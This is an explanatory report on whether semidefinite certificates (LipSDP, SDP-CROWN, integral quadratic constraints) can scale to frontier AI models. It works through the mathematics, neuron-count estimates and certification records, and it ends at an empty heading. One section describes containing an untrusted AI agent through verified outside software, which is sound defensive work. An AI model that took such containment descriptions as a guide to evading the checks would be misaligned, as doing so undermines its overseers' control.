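# Whether semidefinite certificates can reach frontier-scale AI models

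## What a semidefinite certificate proves and how large frontier models are

A semidefinite certificate is a proof about a neural network, or about a feedback loop that contains one, in the form of a matrix inequality. If the inequality holds, it bounds how the system can behave over a whole set of inputs, including untested ones. Passing tests, however many, doesn't guarantee how the system will behave on other inputs. The methods come from control engineering, and researchers have applied them mostly to networks small by current standards. The largest AI models have around a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Whether a certificate could ever cover such a model depends first on what the inequality requires and how large it gets.

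### Semidefinite matrices and programs

A matrix M is symmetric if its entry in row i and column j equals its entry in row j and column i. The quadratic form of M is the sum of Mᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ over all i and j, where v is a list of numbers with one entry for each row of M. If M is symmetric and this sum is at least zero for every v, then M is positive semidefinite, written M ⪰ 0.

The two-by-two matrix with t in both diagonal entries and 1 in the other two has the quadratic form ta² + 2ab + tb² for v = (a, b). At t = 1 this equals (a + b)², which is never negative, so the matrix is positive semidefinite. At any t below 1, setting a = 1 and b = −1 gives 2t − 2, which is negative, so the matrix is not positive semidefinite.

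The matrix entries in that calculation depend linearly on an unknown, t, and the requirement that such a matrix be positive semidefinite is called a linear matrix inequality (LMI). Finding the smallest t that meets the requirement is a semidefinite program (SDP), which minimizes a linear quantity subject to an LMI. SDPs are convex, meaning that any blend of two admissible solutions is also admissible, so a solver cannot get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the global one. Here the smallest t is 1, and the square (a + b)² proves that t = 1 works. Anyone can check this by expanding the square, without trusting the solver.

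The same argument shows that the outer product of any list of numbers u with itself, which is the matrix with entries uᵢuⱼ, is positive semidefinite. Its quadratic form is the square of u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …, which is never negative.

### Lipschitz bounds

These certificates most often prove a Lipschitz bound, which is a number L such that the output of a function f never changes by more than L times the change in its input. In symbols, |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all inputs x and y, where the bars denote ordinary length.

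Given an upper bound L on a classifier's Lipschitz constant, *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) proves that no change to the input of length below m/(√2·L) can alter the classifier's answer, where m is the margin by which that answer's score leads the runner-up's. If L is twice as high as it needs to be, the radius within which the answer is guaranteed is halved. For a network that controls a machine, L limits how strongly the controller can react to changes in its measurements, and engineers can use that limit to show that the whole control loop is stable.

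Syed and Hu (2025) point out in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* that computing the smallest valid L exactly is NP-hard, so nobody expects an efficient method that works for every network. In practice, researchers look for an upper bound that is not too far above the exact value. Control engineers call the gap between the two conservatism.

The norm-product bound takes the least computation. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, then applies an activation function to each resulting number. The largest gain of a weight matrix is the most it can stretch any vector. The ReLU, a common activation function, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so it never increases the distance between two inputs. When one function feeds another, the gain of the pair is at most the product of their gains. *Lipschitz Continuity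 in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the short proof. Multiplying the largest gains of all the layers therefore gives a valid L. This bound is often poor because it allows for the worst case, in which the vector each layer stretches most comes out pointing in the direction the next layer stretches most.

### From a ReLU to the LipSDP inequality

Fazlyab, Robey and their colleagues proposed a sharper method, LipSDP, which replaces each activation function with one fact about it.

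Feed two different inputs to a network and look at a single ReLU. Let Δv be the difference between the two numbers that arrive at it, and Δz the difference between the two that leave. The graph of a ReLU is flat on the left and climbs at slope 1 on the right, so a line through any two of its points has a slope s between 0 and 1. That means Δz = sΔv, and therefore

Δz(Δv − Δz) ≥ 0,

since the left side equals s(1 − s)Δv². This is a quadratic constraint, a quadratic inequality that a component's inputs and outputs always satisfy and that can stand in for the component itself. It holds less information than the ReLU did. The sigmoid and tanh functions satisfy it as well, and so does any other curve whose slope stays between 0 and 1. Anything proved from the constraint alone is true of the real network, but some true facts about the real network no longer follow.

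Now take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂relu(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. The constants b₁ and b₂ cancel as soon as one looks at differences, which leaves Δv = W₁Δx and Δf = W₂Δz. Give each hidden neuron i a nonnegative weight λᵢ, called its multiplier, and form the expression

ρ|Δx|² − |Δf|² − 2·Σ λᵢΔzᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ).

Suppose this expression is nonnegative for all values of Δx and Δz, including combinations the network can never produce. For the combinations it can produce, the quadratic constraints make the sum at the end nonnegative. Since ρ|Δx|² − |Δf|² stays nonnegative even after that sum is subtracted, it must itself be nonnegative, so √ρ is a Lipschitz bound. In robust control, this way of combining constraints is called the S-procedure.

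Every term in the expression is quadratic in Δx and Δz, so the supposition is a statement about a matrix:

```
[   ρI          −W₁ᵀΛ       ]
[                           ]  ⪰  0
[  −ΛW₁      2Λ − W₂ᵀW₂     ]
```

Here I is the identity matrix, Λ is the matrix with the multipliers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ᵀ swaps rows with columns. This is the LipSDP inequality for one hidden layer, in the version with one multiplier per neuron. The weights are known, and the unknowns, ρ and the multipliers, appear linearly, so the inequality is an LMI and minimizing ρ is an SDP. Each further hidden layer adds one block of multipliers on the diagonal and a pair of blocks that link that layer to the previous one.

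The norm-product bound is one solution of this inequality, with multipliers that Syed and Hu give explicitly. A solver that optimizes the multipliers therefore gives a bound at least as tight, and often much tighter.

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, trace the quadratic constraints used on neural networks to robust control, where they describe components that are nonlinear, change over time or are uncertain. A feedback loop nearly always contains something that nobody has modelled exactly, such as a communication link with an unknown delay. If the link starts at rest, then up to any moment the squares of its outputs add up to no more than the squares of its inputs. The constraint has to compare these totals because at a given instant the output may be large while the input is zero. An inequality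 of this sort, on whole signals over time, is called an integral quadratic constraint, or IQC. Like the ReLU constraint, it is given a multiplier and added to the LMI, beside terms for the modelled part of the loop. The resulting certificate covers every component that obeys the inequality, including a delay of any length.

### A network small enough to certify by hand

The network relu(x) + relu(−x) has one input, two hidden neurons and one output. The first neuron outputs x when x is positive, the second outputs −x when x is negative, and each outputs zero otherwise. So the network computes |x|, and its true Lipschitz constant is 1.

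The first layer turns the number 1 into the pair (1, −1), which has length √2, so the layer's gain is √2. The second layer adds the two entries of a pair, and its gain is also √2. The norm-product bound is therefore 2, twice the network's true gain.

For LipSDP, set both multipliers to 1 and try ρ = 1. With W₁ equal to the column (1, −1) and W₂ equal to the row (1, 1), the matrix becomes

```
[  1  −1   1 ]
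[ −1   1  −1 ]
[  1  −1   1 ]
```

This matrix is the outer product of (1, −1, 1) with itself. Its quadratic form is (Δx − Δz₁ + Δz₂)², which is never negative, so the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. No smaller bound holds, so the certificate is exact.

For example, when the input goes from −1 to 2, it changes by 3 and the output changes by 1, from 1 to 2, so ρ|Δx|² − |Δf|² is 9 − 1 = 8. The first neuron's input rises by 3 and its output by 2, which contributes 2 × (3 − 2) = 2. The second neuron's input falls by 3 and its output by 1, which contributes (−1) × (−3 + 1) = 2. Twice the sum of these contributions is also 8, so the square above is zero. It is zero for every pair of inputs, because x always equals relu(x) − relu(−x).

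Other multipliers prove weaker bounds. If both multipliers equal some λ of at least 1, the smallest ρ that works is λ. The norm-product bound corresponds to λ = 2 with ρ = 4, although ρ = 2 would work for that λ. Below λ = 1 the inequality fails for every ρ, because Δx = 0 with Δz₁ = Δz₂ = 1 gives 4λ − 4, which is negative. An SDP solver would therefore choose λ = 1.

The factor-of-2 improvement comes entirely from one extra fact, that a ReLU's output never falls when its input rises. Suppose we replace each ReLU with the absolute value, which also never increases the distance between two inputs. The norm-product calculation stays the same, but the network now computes |x| + |−x| = 2|x|, so 2 is the right answer.

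### Why neurons set the size of the problem

The matrix in the example had three rows, one for the input and two for the neurons. The full LMI has a row for each input and each hidden neuron, and an unknown multiplier for each hidden neuron. The parameters appear only as known numbers inside the matrix, so retraining the network would change the matrix's entries but not its size. Two neighbouring hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each may have a million weights between them, but they add only 2,000 rows and 2,000 multipliers.

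The neuron count, meaning the number of scalar activations, is the right measure for comparing an AI model with the networks that researchers have certified, rather than the headline parameter count. The largest network in the original LipSDP experiments had 50,000 neurons. A matrix with ten million rows would have a hundred trillion entries, though most would be zero because only neighbouring layers interact.

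### Counting the neurons in a frontier model

A large language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and holds most of the neurons in the sense used above. In a mixture-of-experts model, the usual design for the biggest open models, the feed-forward part consists of many separate small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Such a model therefore has two neuron counts, one for the experts active on a given token and one for all the experts.

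Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the configurations of their leading models, so open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have to serve as proxies. Among the largest is Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which released the weights on 5 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active on each token. Moonshot made it by training the earlier Kimi K3 further and replacing some of the attention layers with sparser ones, according to 问舟's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026), on the Chinese news site IT之家. That article mentions no change to the experts, so K3's feed-forward dimensions should be a fair guide to both models.

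The model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers, 92 of them with experts. Each of those has 896 experts to choose from and two shared ones that are always on. The router picks 16, and each expert is 3,072 neurons wide. Per token position, that makes

92 layers × 18 active experts × 3,072 neurons ≈ 5.1 million active neurons.

Counting all 898 experts instead of 18 raises the figure to about 254 million. These figures are estimates because the card doesn't list a neuron count, and they exclude the attention parts and the one layer without experts.

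The neuron count can be checked against the published parameter count. If each expert consists of the usual three weight matrices and works in the 3,584-dimensional space that the card gives for K3's experts, each neuron has 3 × 3,584 = 10,752 parameters. The 254 million neurons would then account for about 2.7 trillion of the published 2.8 trillion parameters. A frontier model of this design has thousands of times fewer neurons than parameters.

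Models nearer to a trillion parameters have fewer neurons. Kimi K2.6, an older Moonshot model, has 60 expert layers, nine active experts out of 385 and a width of 2,048, according to ThakiCloud's *Kimi K2.6*. Mistral Large 4, the current flagship of the French company Mistral, has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4*. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports that it sends each token to four of 128 experts plus a shared one. Its neuron count can be estimated from its predecessor, Mistral Large 3, which the model catalogue ApX lists with 61 layers, the same numbers of experts, a width of 4,096 and a hidden dimension of 7,168. If Large 4 kept that hidden dimension, each of its neurons has 3 × 7,168 = 21,504 parameters. Dividing 1.05 trillion by that figure gives at most 49 million neurons, of which five in every 129 are active.

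| Model | Total parameters | Active neurons per token position | Neurons in all experts, per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.1 million | 254 million |
| Mistral Large 4 (rough) | 1.05 trillion | 1.9 million | 49 million |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 1.1 million | 47 million |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 1.2 million | 32 million |

The relevant column depends on what one wants to prove. A bound over a small neighbourhood of one input, where the router always selects the same experts, needs to cover only the active neurons. A bound over all inputs must cover every expert the router might select. It must also account for switching between experts, because the output can jump when one expert replaces another, and a function that jumps has no Lipschitz bound.

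In round figures, a frontier model has a trillion parameters and about ten million neurons per token position. The neuron figure is somewhat high. A plain count for K3 gives half that many, but K3's neurons are gated, which means each one multiplies two numbers computed from the input, after at least one of them has passed through a curve. The curve and the multiplication each need their own constraint, and counting both brings K3 to 10.2 million. The trillion-parameter models stay at two to four million even when counted this way, so an obstacle that would disappear if the problem were five times smaller is not much of an obstacle for them.

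The number of neurons in the LMI grows with the length of the text that may vary. The weights are the same at every position, but the activations are not, so each position adds its own neurons. If the earlier text is fixed and only the latest token may vary, only the neurons at that token's position count. If any token may vary, the change spreads through attention to every later position, and the neurons at all of those positions count too. K3 accepts 1,048,576 tokens. At 5.1 million active neurons per position, a full context has about 5.3 trillion neurons, or around ten trillion with the round figure. A 10,000-token document has about 50 billion.

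Attention would increase these numbers further. According to SemiAnalysis's summary of K3's configuration file, the model has 24 layers that compare each token with all the earlier ones. Each of these layers has 96 heads, which make the comparison separately, and each head computes one weight for every earlier position. For the last token of a full context, this adds 2.4 billion weights. All of them are outputs of the softmax, a nonlinear function that needs its own quadratic constraints.

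## The largest systems certified so far

The largest network certified after training with a bound derived from an SDP has 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) certified it without solving an SDP. Methods that solve an SDP for each image tend to work on much smaller networks. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) tested its method on digit classifiers with at most 1,800 neurons.

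Guarantees built into a model's architecture cover much larger models. LipNeXt, an image classifier with 2 billion parameters, satisfies a Lipschitz bound whatever its weights are. For comparison with verifiers that don't use SDPs, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists a network with 138 million parameters as the largest entered.

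The table groups the records by what the researchers did. Dashes mark missing figures.

| What was done | System | Year | Neurons | Parameters | Property | Trained to be certifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDP solved after training | Single SDP of Fazlyab and colleagues | 2019 | 5,000 | — | Range of outputs for a box of inputs | No |
| SDP solved after training | LipSDP | 2019 | 50,000 | — | Lipschitz bound for all inputs | No |
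| SDP solved after training | Digit classifier of Boyer and colleagues | 2026 | At most 1,800 | Under 0.5 million | Right class in a box around one image | Trained against attacks |
| Bound borrowed from an SDP | SDP-CROWN | 2025 | 65,000 | 2.47 million | Right class in a ball around one image | Yes |
| Feedback loop | Controller of Fazlyab and colleagues | 2019 | 48 | 641 | The system never leaves a small region | No |
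| Feedback loop | Loop with a 5,000-layer network | — | — | — | Bound on the whole loop | — |
| Single attention head | GPT-2, one head at a time | — | — | About 0.2 million per head in the smallest GPT-2 | Bound on one head | No |
| Certificate by construction | LipNeXt | 2026 | — | 2 billion | Lipschitz bound for all inputs | Yes |
| No SDP, for comparison | VGG-16, in VNN-COMP | 2026 | About 13.6 million | 138 million | Right class when one or more pixels change (attempted) | No |

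Chiu and colleagues put the practical limit for SDP verifiers at about 10,000 neurons, even with hardware acceleration and the 2020 first-order solver. LipSDP exceeded that limit because it has roughly one unknown per neuron, instead of one per pair of neurons as in the SDPs they considered.

### Five thousand neurons in 2019

Fazlyab and colleagues' safety-verification method takes a set of possible inputs, usually a box, and proves that the outputs stay within given limits. It combines quadratic constraints as LipSDP does. For a network with one hidden layer, it can work with only one multiplier per neuron, whereas the number of unknowns in an earlier SDP relaxation grew with the square of the neuron count.

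On a personal computer with 8 GB of memory, the earlier relaxation ran out of memory at 1,600 neurons, while the new SDP could handle up to 5,000. But going from 200 neurons to 3,000, a factor of 15, made the solver take almost 1,000 times as long.

In *A Survey of Recent Scalability Improvements for Semidefinite Programming*, Majumdar, Hall and Ahmadi (2019) attribute the figure of roughly 5,000 neurons to a modular approach that exploits the network's layers. In the original paper, Fazlyab and colleagues instead give 5,000 as the size that a single SDP could handle for one hidden layer. They propose the modular approach, which solves a sequence of small SDPs layer by layer, for deep networks above that size, and warn that it loosens the bounds. The 5,000 figure is therefore not evidence that the method can handle deep networks. Their plots of output sets for deeper networks go up to four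 hidden layers of 100 neurons.

They also certified a feedback loop. The controller is a network with two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 neurons, that imitates a slower controller that plans several steps ahead. It steers a system described by two numbers that must each stay between −5 and 5. The certificate proves that if both numbers start within 0.65 of zero, they stay there forever. The guarantee is strong because it covers all future time, but the region and the network are both small.

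### SDP-CROWN and its one extra parameter per layer

SDP-CROWN improves linear bound propagation, the method behind most verifiers that scale. Bound propagation works backwards through a network to build a linear function of the input that never exceeds the classifier's margin on the allowed set. A linear function is easy to minimize over a ball or a box, and if the minimum is positive, no input in the set can change the classifier's answer.

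The weakness of bound propagation is that it handles each neuron separately. When the allowed set is a ball of radius ρ, it has to use the box around the ball, whose corners lie √n·ρ from the centre in n dimensions.

A layer of n ReLUs shows what this costs. Suppose their inputs x₁, …, xₙ form a vector of length at most 1, and we want a linear upper bound on the sum of their outputs. Each output can be written as

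relu(x) = x/2 + |x|/2.

The first half is already linear, so only the sum of the terms |xᵢ|/2 needs a bound. Taken one at a time, each |xᵢ| is at most 1, which makes the sum at most n/2. This ignores the fact that the inputs cannot all be large at once. To use that fact, pick any positive number λ and note that

|xᵢ|/2 ≤ λxᵢ²/2 + 1/(8λ),

because the right side minus the left side is a perfect square. Adding up all n inequalities, and using the fact that the squares of the inputs sum to at most 1, gives a bound of λ/2 + n/(8λ). The best choice is λ = √n/2, and the bound is then √n/2, which is √n times smaller than n/2.

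With 10,000 neurons, the constant falls from 5,000 to 50. The linear half adds at most another 50, so the layer's total output is at most 100, which is its true maximum. The neuron-by-neuron bound on the same total is 5,050.

SDP-CROWN adds only one parameter, λ, to each layer, whereas a traditional SDP relaxation has n² unknowns for a layer of n neurons. λ is the multiplier on a single quadratic constraint, which requires the inputs to lie in a ball. Chiu and colleagues write down the dual of a small SDP and simplify it by hand until only λ remains, so the computer never has to solve an SDP. Every positive λ gives a valid bound, so the software can tune λ by gradient ascent, along with the slopes that bound propagation already adjusts, and stop at any step.

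The constant can improve by at most a factor of √n. The proof covers a single layer of ReLUs and a ball centred at zero, and the evidence for whole networks is experimental. Chiu and colleagues measured certified robust accuracy on 200 test images per network. This is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no change within a given radius alters the answer. No method can certify an image for which an attack succeeds, so attacks give an upper limit on certified accuracy.

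| Network | Limit set by attacks | SDP-CROWN | Norm-product bound | Best other bound propagation | Full SDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 54% | 32.5% | 29% | 41% | 53% |
| Large digit classifier | 84% | 79.5% | 77% | 0% | Too slow |
| CNN-B, CIFAR-10 photographs | 59.5% | 49.5% | 33% | 3% | Too slow |
| ConvLarge, CIFAR-10 photographs | 72.5% | 63.5% | 47.5% | 6% | Too slow |

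On ConvLarge, the network with 65,000 neurons, SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image and came within nine percentage points of the limit. The other bound-propagation methods certified almost nothing, although some took more than four minutes per image.

SDP-CROWN compares less well on the smallest network, where it certified 32.5% of the images. A full SDP certified 53%, nearly all the images that the attacks had not ruled out. SDP-CROWN needs less computation but loses much of the full SDP's tightness, at least on this network. The loss on the larger networks is unknown because nobody can run the full SDP on them.

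The record accuracies don't carry over to networks trained in the ordinary way, because Chiu and colleagues retrained every network to have a small norm-product bound so that the guarantees wouldn't be vacuous. The radius for ConvLarge is also tiny, at 8/255 on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. An attacker could change one colour value by 8 of its 255 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values by about a seventh of a step each.

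### One SDP for all the classes

To certify an image, a verifier has to show that the right class outscores every other class. Earlier SDP methods solve a separate problem for each wrong class, so each image requires nine problems for the ten digits and 99 for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Boyer and colleagues solve only one problem per image.

They give each wrong class a variable that must be 0 or 1, require the variables to add up to 1, and minimize the right class's lead over the class whose variable is 1. The minimum is the smallest lead over any wrong class, so this single problem has the same answer as the worst of the separate problems for each wrong class. That equality holds for the exact problem, but they solve an SDP relaxation of it, with further inequalities added to tighten the relaxation.

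They also shrink the problem by removing neurons. Within a small box around an image, the inputs to many ReLUs never change sign. If a ReLU's input stays negative throughout the box, its output is always zero and the neuron can be removed. If the input stays positive, the ReLU outputs it unchanged, so a linear expression in the earlier layers can replace the neuron. Only the unstable neurons, whose inputs can take either sign, keep their rows in the matrix.

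Substituting out the always-positive neurons creates products between neurons in layers that aren't neighbours. These products don't fit in the blocks of the method's big matrix, because each block covers just two neighbouring layers. Boyer and colleagues replace them with linear bounds, which loosens the certificate slightly.

They tested three fully connected networks on a 64-core machine:

- The network called 9x100, with layers of 100 neurons, classifies digits. Each pixel could change by 0.026. The new method certified 25 of the 96 images that the network classified correctly and took about 98 minutes per image. Two older SDP methods certified 41, one of them in about nine minutes.
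- The 9x200 network has layers twice as wide, and each pixel could change by 0.015. Here the new method certified 71 of 100 images, against 56 for the older two. It took 84 minutes per image, while the older methods took 203 minutes and 15 minutes.
- On a network for CIFAR-100, with changes of 0.001 per pixel, it certified 121 of 139 images in about 35 minutes each. The older methods needed 20 and 26 hours for a single image.

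The CIFAR-100 result is the most impressive for speed because it takes one SDP instead of 99. But Boyer and colleagues drew their sample from 1,000 images, of which the network classified only 139 correctly, so certifying 87% of the correct answers covers 12% of the images. A change of 0.001 is only about a quarter of one brightness step.

On the digit networks, the method improves tightness but not speed. Because it solves fewer SDPs, it can include more of the extra inequalities, using 60% of them on the 9x200 network, compared with 10% for the older method that uses them. On 9x100, the loss from the linear bounds that come with pruning outweighs this gain. Even the best of these results takes more than an hour per image for a network with fewer than 2,000 neurons, so the method makes SDPs practical for more classes but not for much bigger networks.

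### What verifiers manage without SDPs

VNN-COMP is an annual contest between software tools for proving or refuting given properties of neural networks. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 553 networks. None of the teams describes its tool as solving SDPs. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound, which splits a hard problem into two easier ones according to whether a particular ReLU is on or off.

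The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, 56 times as many as ConvLarge. The standard VGG-16 layout implies about 13.6 million ReLUs. That is more than the roughly ten million neurons for one token position in a frontier model, so neuron count alone doesn't stop people from attempting a proof.

However, much depends on what the tools had to prove. The 18 VGG-16 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. A change to one pixel spreads slowly from layer to layer and, given the same layout, can reach at most about 3% of the neurons. The entry also shows only that the tools attempted these problems, not that they proved every property.

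The contest's networks that look more like language models are far smaller. Its main transformer benchmark consists of two image classifiers, each with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, two or three layers and three attention heads. The α,β-CROWN team proposed them and kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. The two classifiers label about 60% of images correctly.

The contest also has a chatbot safety benchmark, in which the task is to recognize certain kinds of question however they are worded. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters labels the list. The tools verify only the classifier. One control benchmark requires a proof that a small simulated aircraft is stable under a neural controller with 275 parameters. SDP methods are therefore not the only ones applied to small feedback loops. A proof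 about a feedback loop has to cover a whole region of states and how the system behaves over time, whereas an image proof covers only inputs close to one image.

### How far this is from a trillion parameters

A trillion-parameter model has about 400,000 times as many parameters as ConvLarge and 500 times as many as LipNeXt. These ratios reflect different achievements, so the smaller one is not a better estimate of the same gap.

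The 400,000 figure is the size of the largest trained network about which a verifier can prove something before it runs out of time or its bound becomes useless. If the gap between this figure and frontier scale closed, researchers could in principle examine an existing model, although even this record depended partly on how ConvLarge was trained.

LipNeXt doesn't require a search for a certificate, because its architecture keeps the Lipschitz bound in place at any size. SLL layers work on the same principle. The 500-fold gap therefore reflects how large a network people can train under these restrictions, and how well that network performs its task. Closing the gap would produce a new trillion-parameter model with a guarantee, but it would prove nothing about existing models.

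Neuron counts measure the first gap better than parameter counts do, because the number of neurons sets the size of the problem. In the easiest version of the task, only the latest token can vary, and the round figure of ten million neurons is about 150 times ConvLarge's 65,000. In the more useful version, any token in a 10,000-token document can vary, so the same figure for each token gives 100 billion neurons, around 1.5 million times ConvLarge's total. The parameter ratio therefore greatly overstates the difficulty of the easiest version and understates that of the more useful one.

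The records also differ in how much of the input space they cover. SDP-CROWN proves a local bound, which holds in a ball around one image. LipNeXt has a global bound, which holds for every pair of inputs and so has to allow for the steepest slope anywhere. For example, the best global Lipschitz bound for the single neuron relu(50x − 500) is 50, because its output rises with slope 50 once x passes 10. But the output is always zero when x is between −1 and 1, so a local bound on that range can be zero.

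ConvLarge shows the same trade-off. The norm-product bound is global, so it needs only one calculation for the whole network, which took 1.2 seconds. Certifying each image then takes little more than running the network and checking the margin. This bound certified 47.5% of the images. SDP-CROWN's local bounds certified 63.5%, but they need a new calculation for each image, which took 73 seconds.

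Current frontier models may have no global Lipschitz bound, because their outputs can jump when they switch between experts. That would leave local bounds, which someone would have to recompute for every new prompt.

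## The case that these certificates belong to small controllers and components

The view that semidefinite certificates belong in small controllers and components can rest on three different claims. The most modest is that present methods do not scale to large models. A much bolder one is that no convex method will ever give useful bounds on a large general-purpose model. The third is that nobody needs such bounds, because engineers can put the guarantee in a small component beside the model. This third claim would still hold after a breakthrough in solvers, and it is the only one engineers can use to decide what to build.

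### Present methods do not scale

Majumdar and colleagues surveyed semidefinite programming in control, robotics and machine learning in 2019 and called scalability its "one serious impediment". Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues tried to remove that impediment the following year in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020). Their first-order solver needs memory that grows linearly with the number of neurons, rather than with the fourth power of that number. In principle it runs on a network of any size, but they wrote that it could not yet handle state-of-the-art models and pointed to smaller models in safety-critical systems, such as "learned controllers running on embedded systems".

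Looseness stopped them. They worked with image classifiers that nobody had trained to be easy to certify. On one with about 10,000 neurons, attacks showed that no method could certify more than 53% of the images, and the solver certified 39.6%. On another with about 20,000 neurons, the limit was 64% and the solver certified 32.8%. The shortfall grew from 13 percentage points to 31, and in preliminary tests it kept growing with network size.

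Five years later, SDP-CROWN set a record a little over three times as large, but it depended on special training, so progress on ordinary networks has been slower than that ratio suggests.

Larger networks have been certified in feedback loops. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, used a laptop with 16 GB of memory to certify loops containing a network of 250,000 neurons, in 5,000 layers of 50. These were synthetic tests with very narrow layers, and the method avoids solving the full SDP, which ran out of memory at 80 layers, or 4,000 neurons.

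*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of a neighbouring field, puts the limit for formal verifiers in general at roughly ten million parameters. Above that size, they time out or give bounds too loose to use. A trillion-parameter model is 100,000 times larger, so the claim is right about present methods, but this doesn't show whether future solvers will fail too.

### No convex method will give useful bounds on a large general-purpose model

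*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) defends part of this claim, arguing that a global Lipschitz bound is the wrong kind of constraint for a language model for three reasons. First, the bound measures distance between the lists of numbers that represent tokens, but people change a prompt by replacing whole tokens, so a guarantee that holds for a small distance around one token may cover no other token. Second, the bounds become looser with each layer. Third, limiting how sharply the output can change prevents attention from concentrating on a single earlier token, which a model has to do when it copies a name or follows an algorithm. The paper concludes that training under such a bound produces "certificates too weak to justify the capability loss".

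Their argument relies on earlier experiments by others and concerns global Lipschitz bounds imposed on the whole model. It does not address local bounds or other properties. They propose instead to approximate the model by a weighted automaton, a machine with finitely many states and a number attached to each transition. So far their construction starts from a one-layer transformer.

Other support for the claim comes from hardness results, known limits on some convex relaxations, and the growing shortfall that Dathathri and colleagues measured. But their experiments also show the danger of judging all convex methods by one of them. On a digit classifier, the widely used linear relaxation certified 0.4% of the images, while their SDP certified 87.8%. Attacks showed that no method could certify more than 95.2%. The claim that no convex method will ever work on a large model is a forecast, and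 the evidence for it comes from networks with at least thousands of times fewer parameters.

### The guarantee can sit outside the model

In control engineering, Du and Chan (2026) argue in *Large Language Models in the Loop* for leaving the model uncertified. In their design, a language model acts as a slow supervisor, picking targets, limits and settings every few seconds or minutes, while a fast conventional controller with its own proof keeps the machine stable. They note that language models lack the boundedness and Lipschitz continuity that proofs about learned controllers usually assume. They also find that guarantees weaken as the model moves closer to the fast loop. Guarantees are strongest when the model writes controller code offline, which engineers verify before use, and weakest when it issues motor commands itself.

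Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, apply the same idea to the safety of AI agents. They assume that the model may choose any action the surrounding software offers, in any order, and prove that the software still never breaks a stated policy, such as a ban on sending data to unauthorized addresses. They compare this to a nuclear reactor whose control rods drop under gravity when active control is lost. Their proof is for PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building agents. It concerns ordinary program code and uses no SDP. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which sets out a general programme for proofs about AI systems, also allows guarantees about an AI's output when the AI itself is uninterpretable.

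Robust control can do this with an LMI by treating the large model as an uncertain block described only by a limit on its gain. The block has gain at most g if, up to any moment, the size of its output is at most g times the size of its input, where the size of a signal is the square root of the sum of its squared values over time. This limit is an integral quadratic constraint like the one for the communication link with an unknown delay, and it adds a single multiplier to the LMI.

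In a spacecraft docking example from Wang and colleagues, a network with 514 neurons reads four measurements and adds a correction to the commands for two thrust channels. The full LMI has 522 rows, eight of them for the spacecraft, the uncertain thrusters and the disturbances. If a single limit on the network's gain replaces the description of its neurons, the network needs only two rows, one for each output, and the LMI has ten. Ten rows would also be enough for a trillion-parameter model that read the same measurements and commanded the same thrusters.

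The smaller, ten-row LMI gives a weaker bound on the gain from thrust disturbances to the spacecraft's position and velocity. Its best bound is 1.79, compared with 1.15 for the full LMI, because a single number cannot describe how the network and the spacecraft interact.

### A loop with room for any block of gain below 2

Suppose that everything in the loop except the model has gain 0.5. Call the signal entering the model e, the model's output u, and the signal that the rest of the loop sends back r. An outside disturbance d is added on the way, so e = d + r. If the model's gain is at most g and the loop starts at rest, the sizes of these signals up to any moment satisfy

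|e| ≤ |d| + |r| ≤ |d| + 0.5|u| ≤ |d| + 0.5g|e|.

The product 0.5g is the loop gain. If it is below 1, moving the last term to the left gives

|e| ≤ |d| / (1 − 0.5g).

By the small-gain theorem, any block with gain below 2 is therefore admissible, whatever it contains. If the block's gain is at most 1.5, the loop gain is at most 0.75, and the signal entering the model is at most 4 times the size of the disturbance. If the limit is 1.9, the signal can be up to 20 times the size of the disturbance.

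The fourfold bound also has a semidefinite certificate, with one multiplier for the model and one for the rest of the loop:

16d² − e² = (4/3)(2.25e² − u²) + (16/3)(0.25u² − r²) + 12(e − (4/3)r)².

Substituting d = e − r and expanding both sides confirms that they are equal. Summed over time, the first bracket is at least zero because the model's gain is at most 1.5, and the second is at least zero because the rest of the loop has gain 0.5. The last term is a square, so the left side also sums to at least zero. This means that e is at most four times the size of d, and the certificate has no entry for a neuron or a weight.

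No smaller factor would be valid for every admissible block. If the model multiplies its input by 1.5 and the rest of the loop multiplies by 0.5, then r = 0.75e, and e is exactly 4d.

### Enforcing the limit at run time

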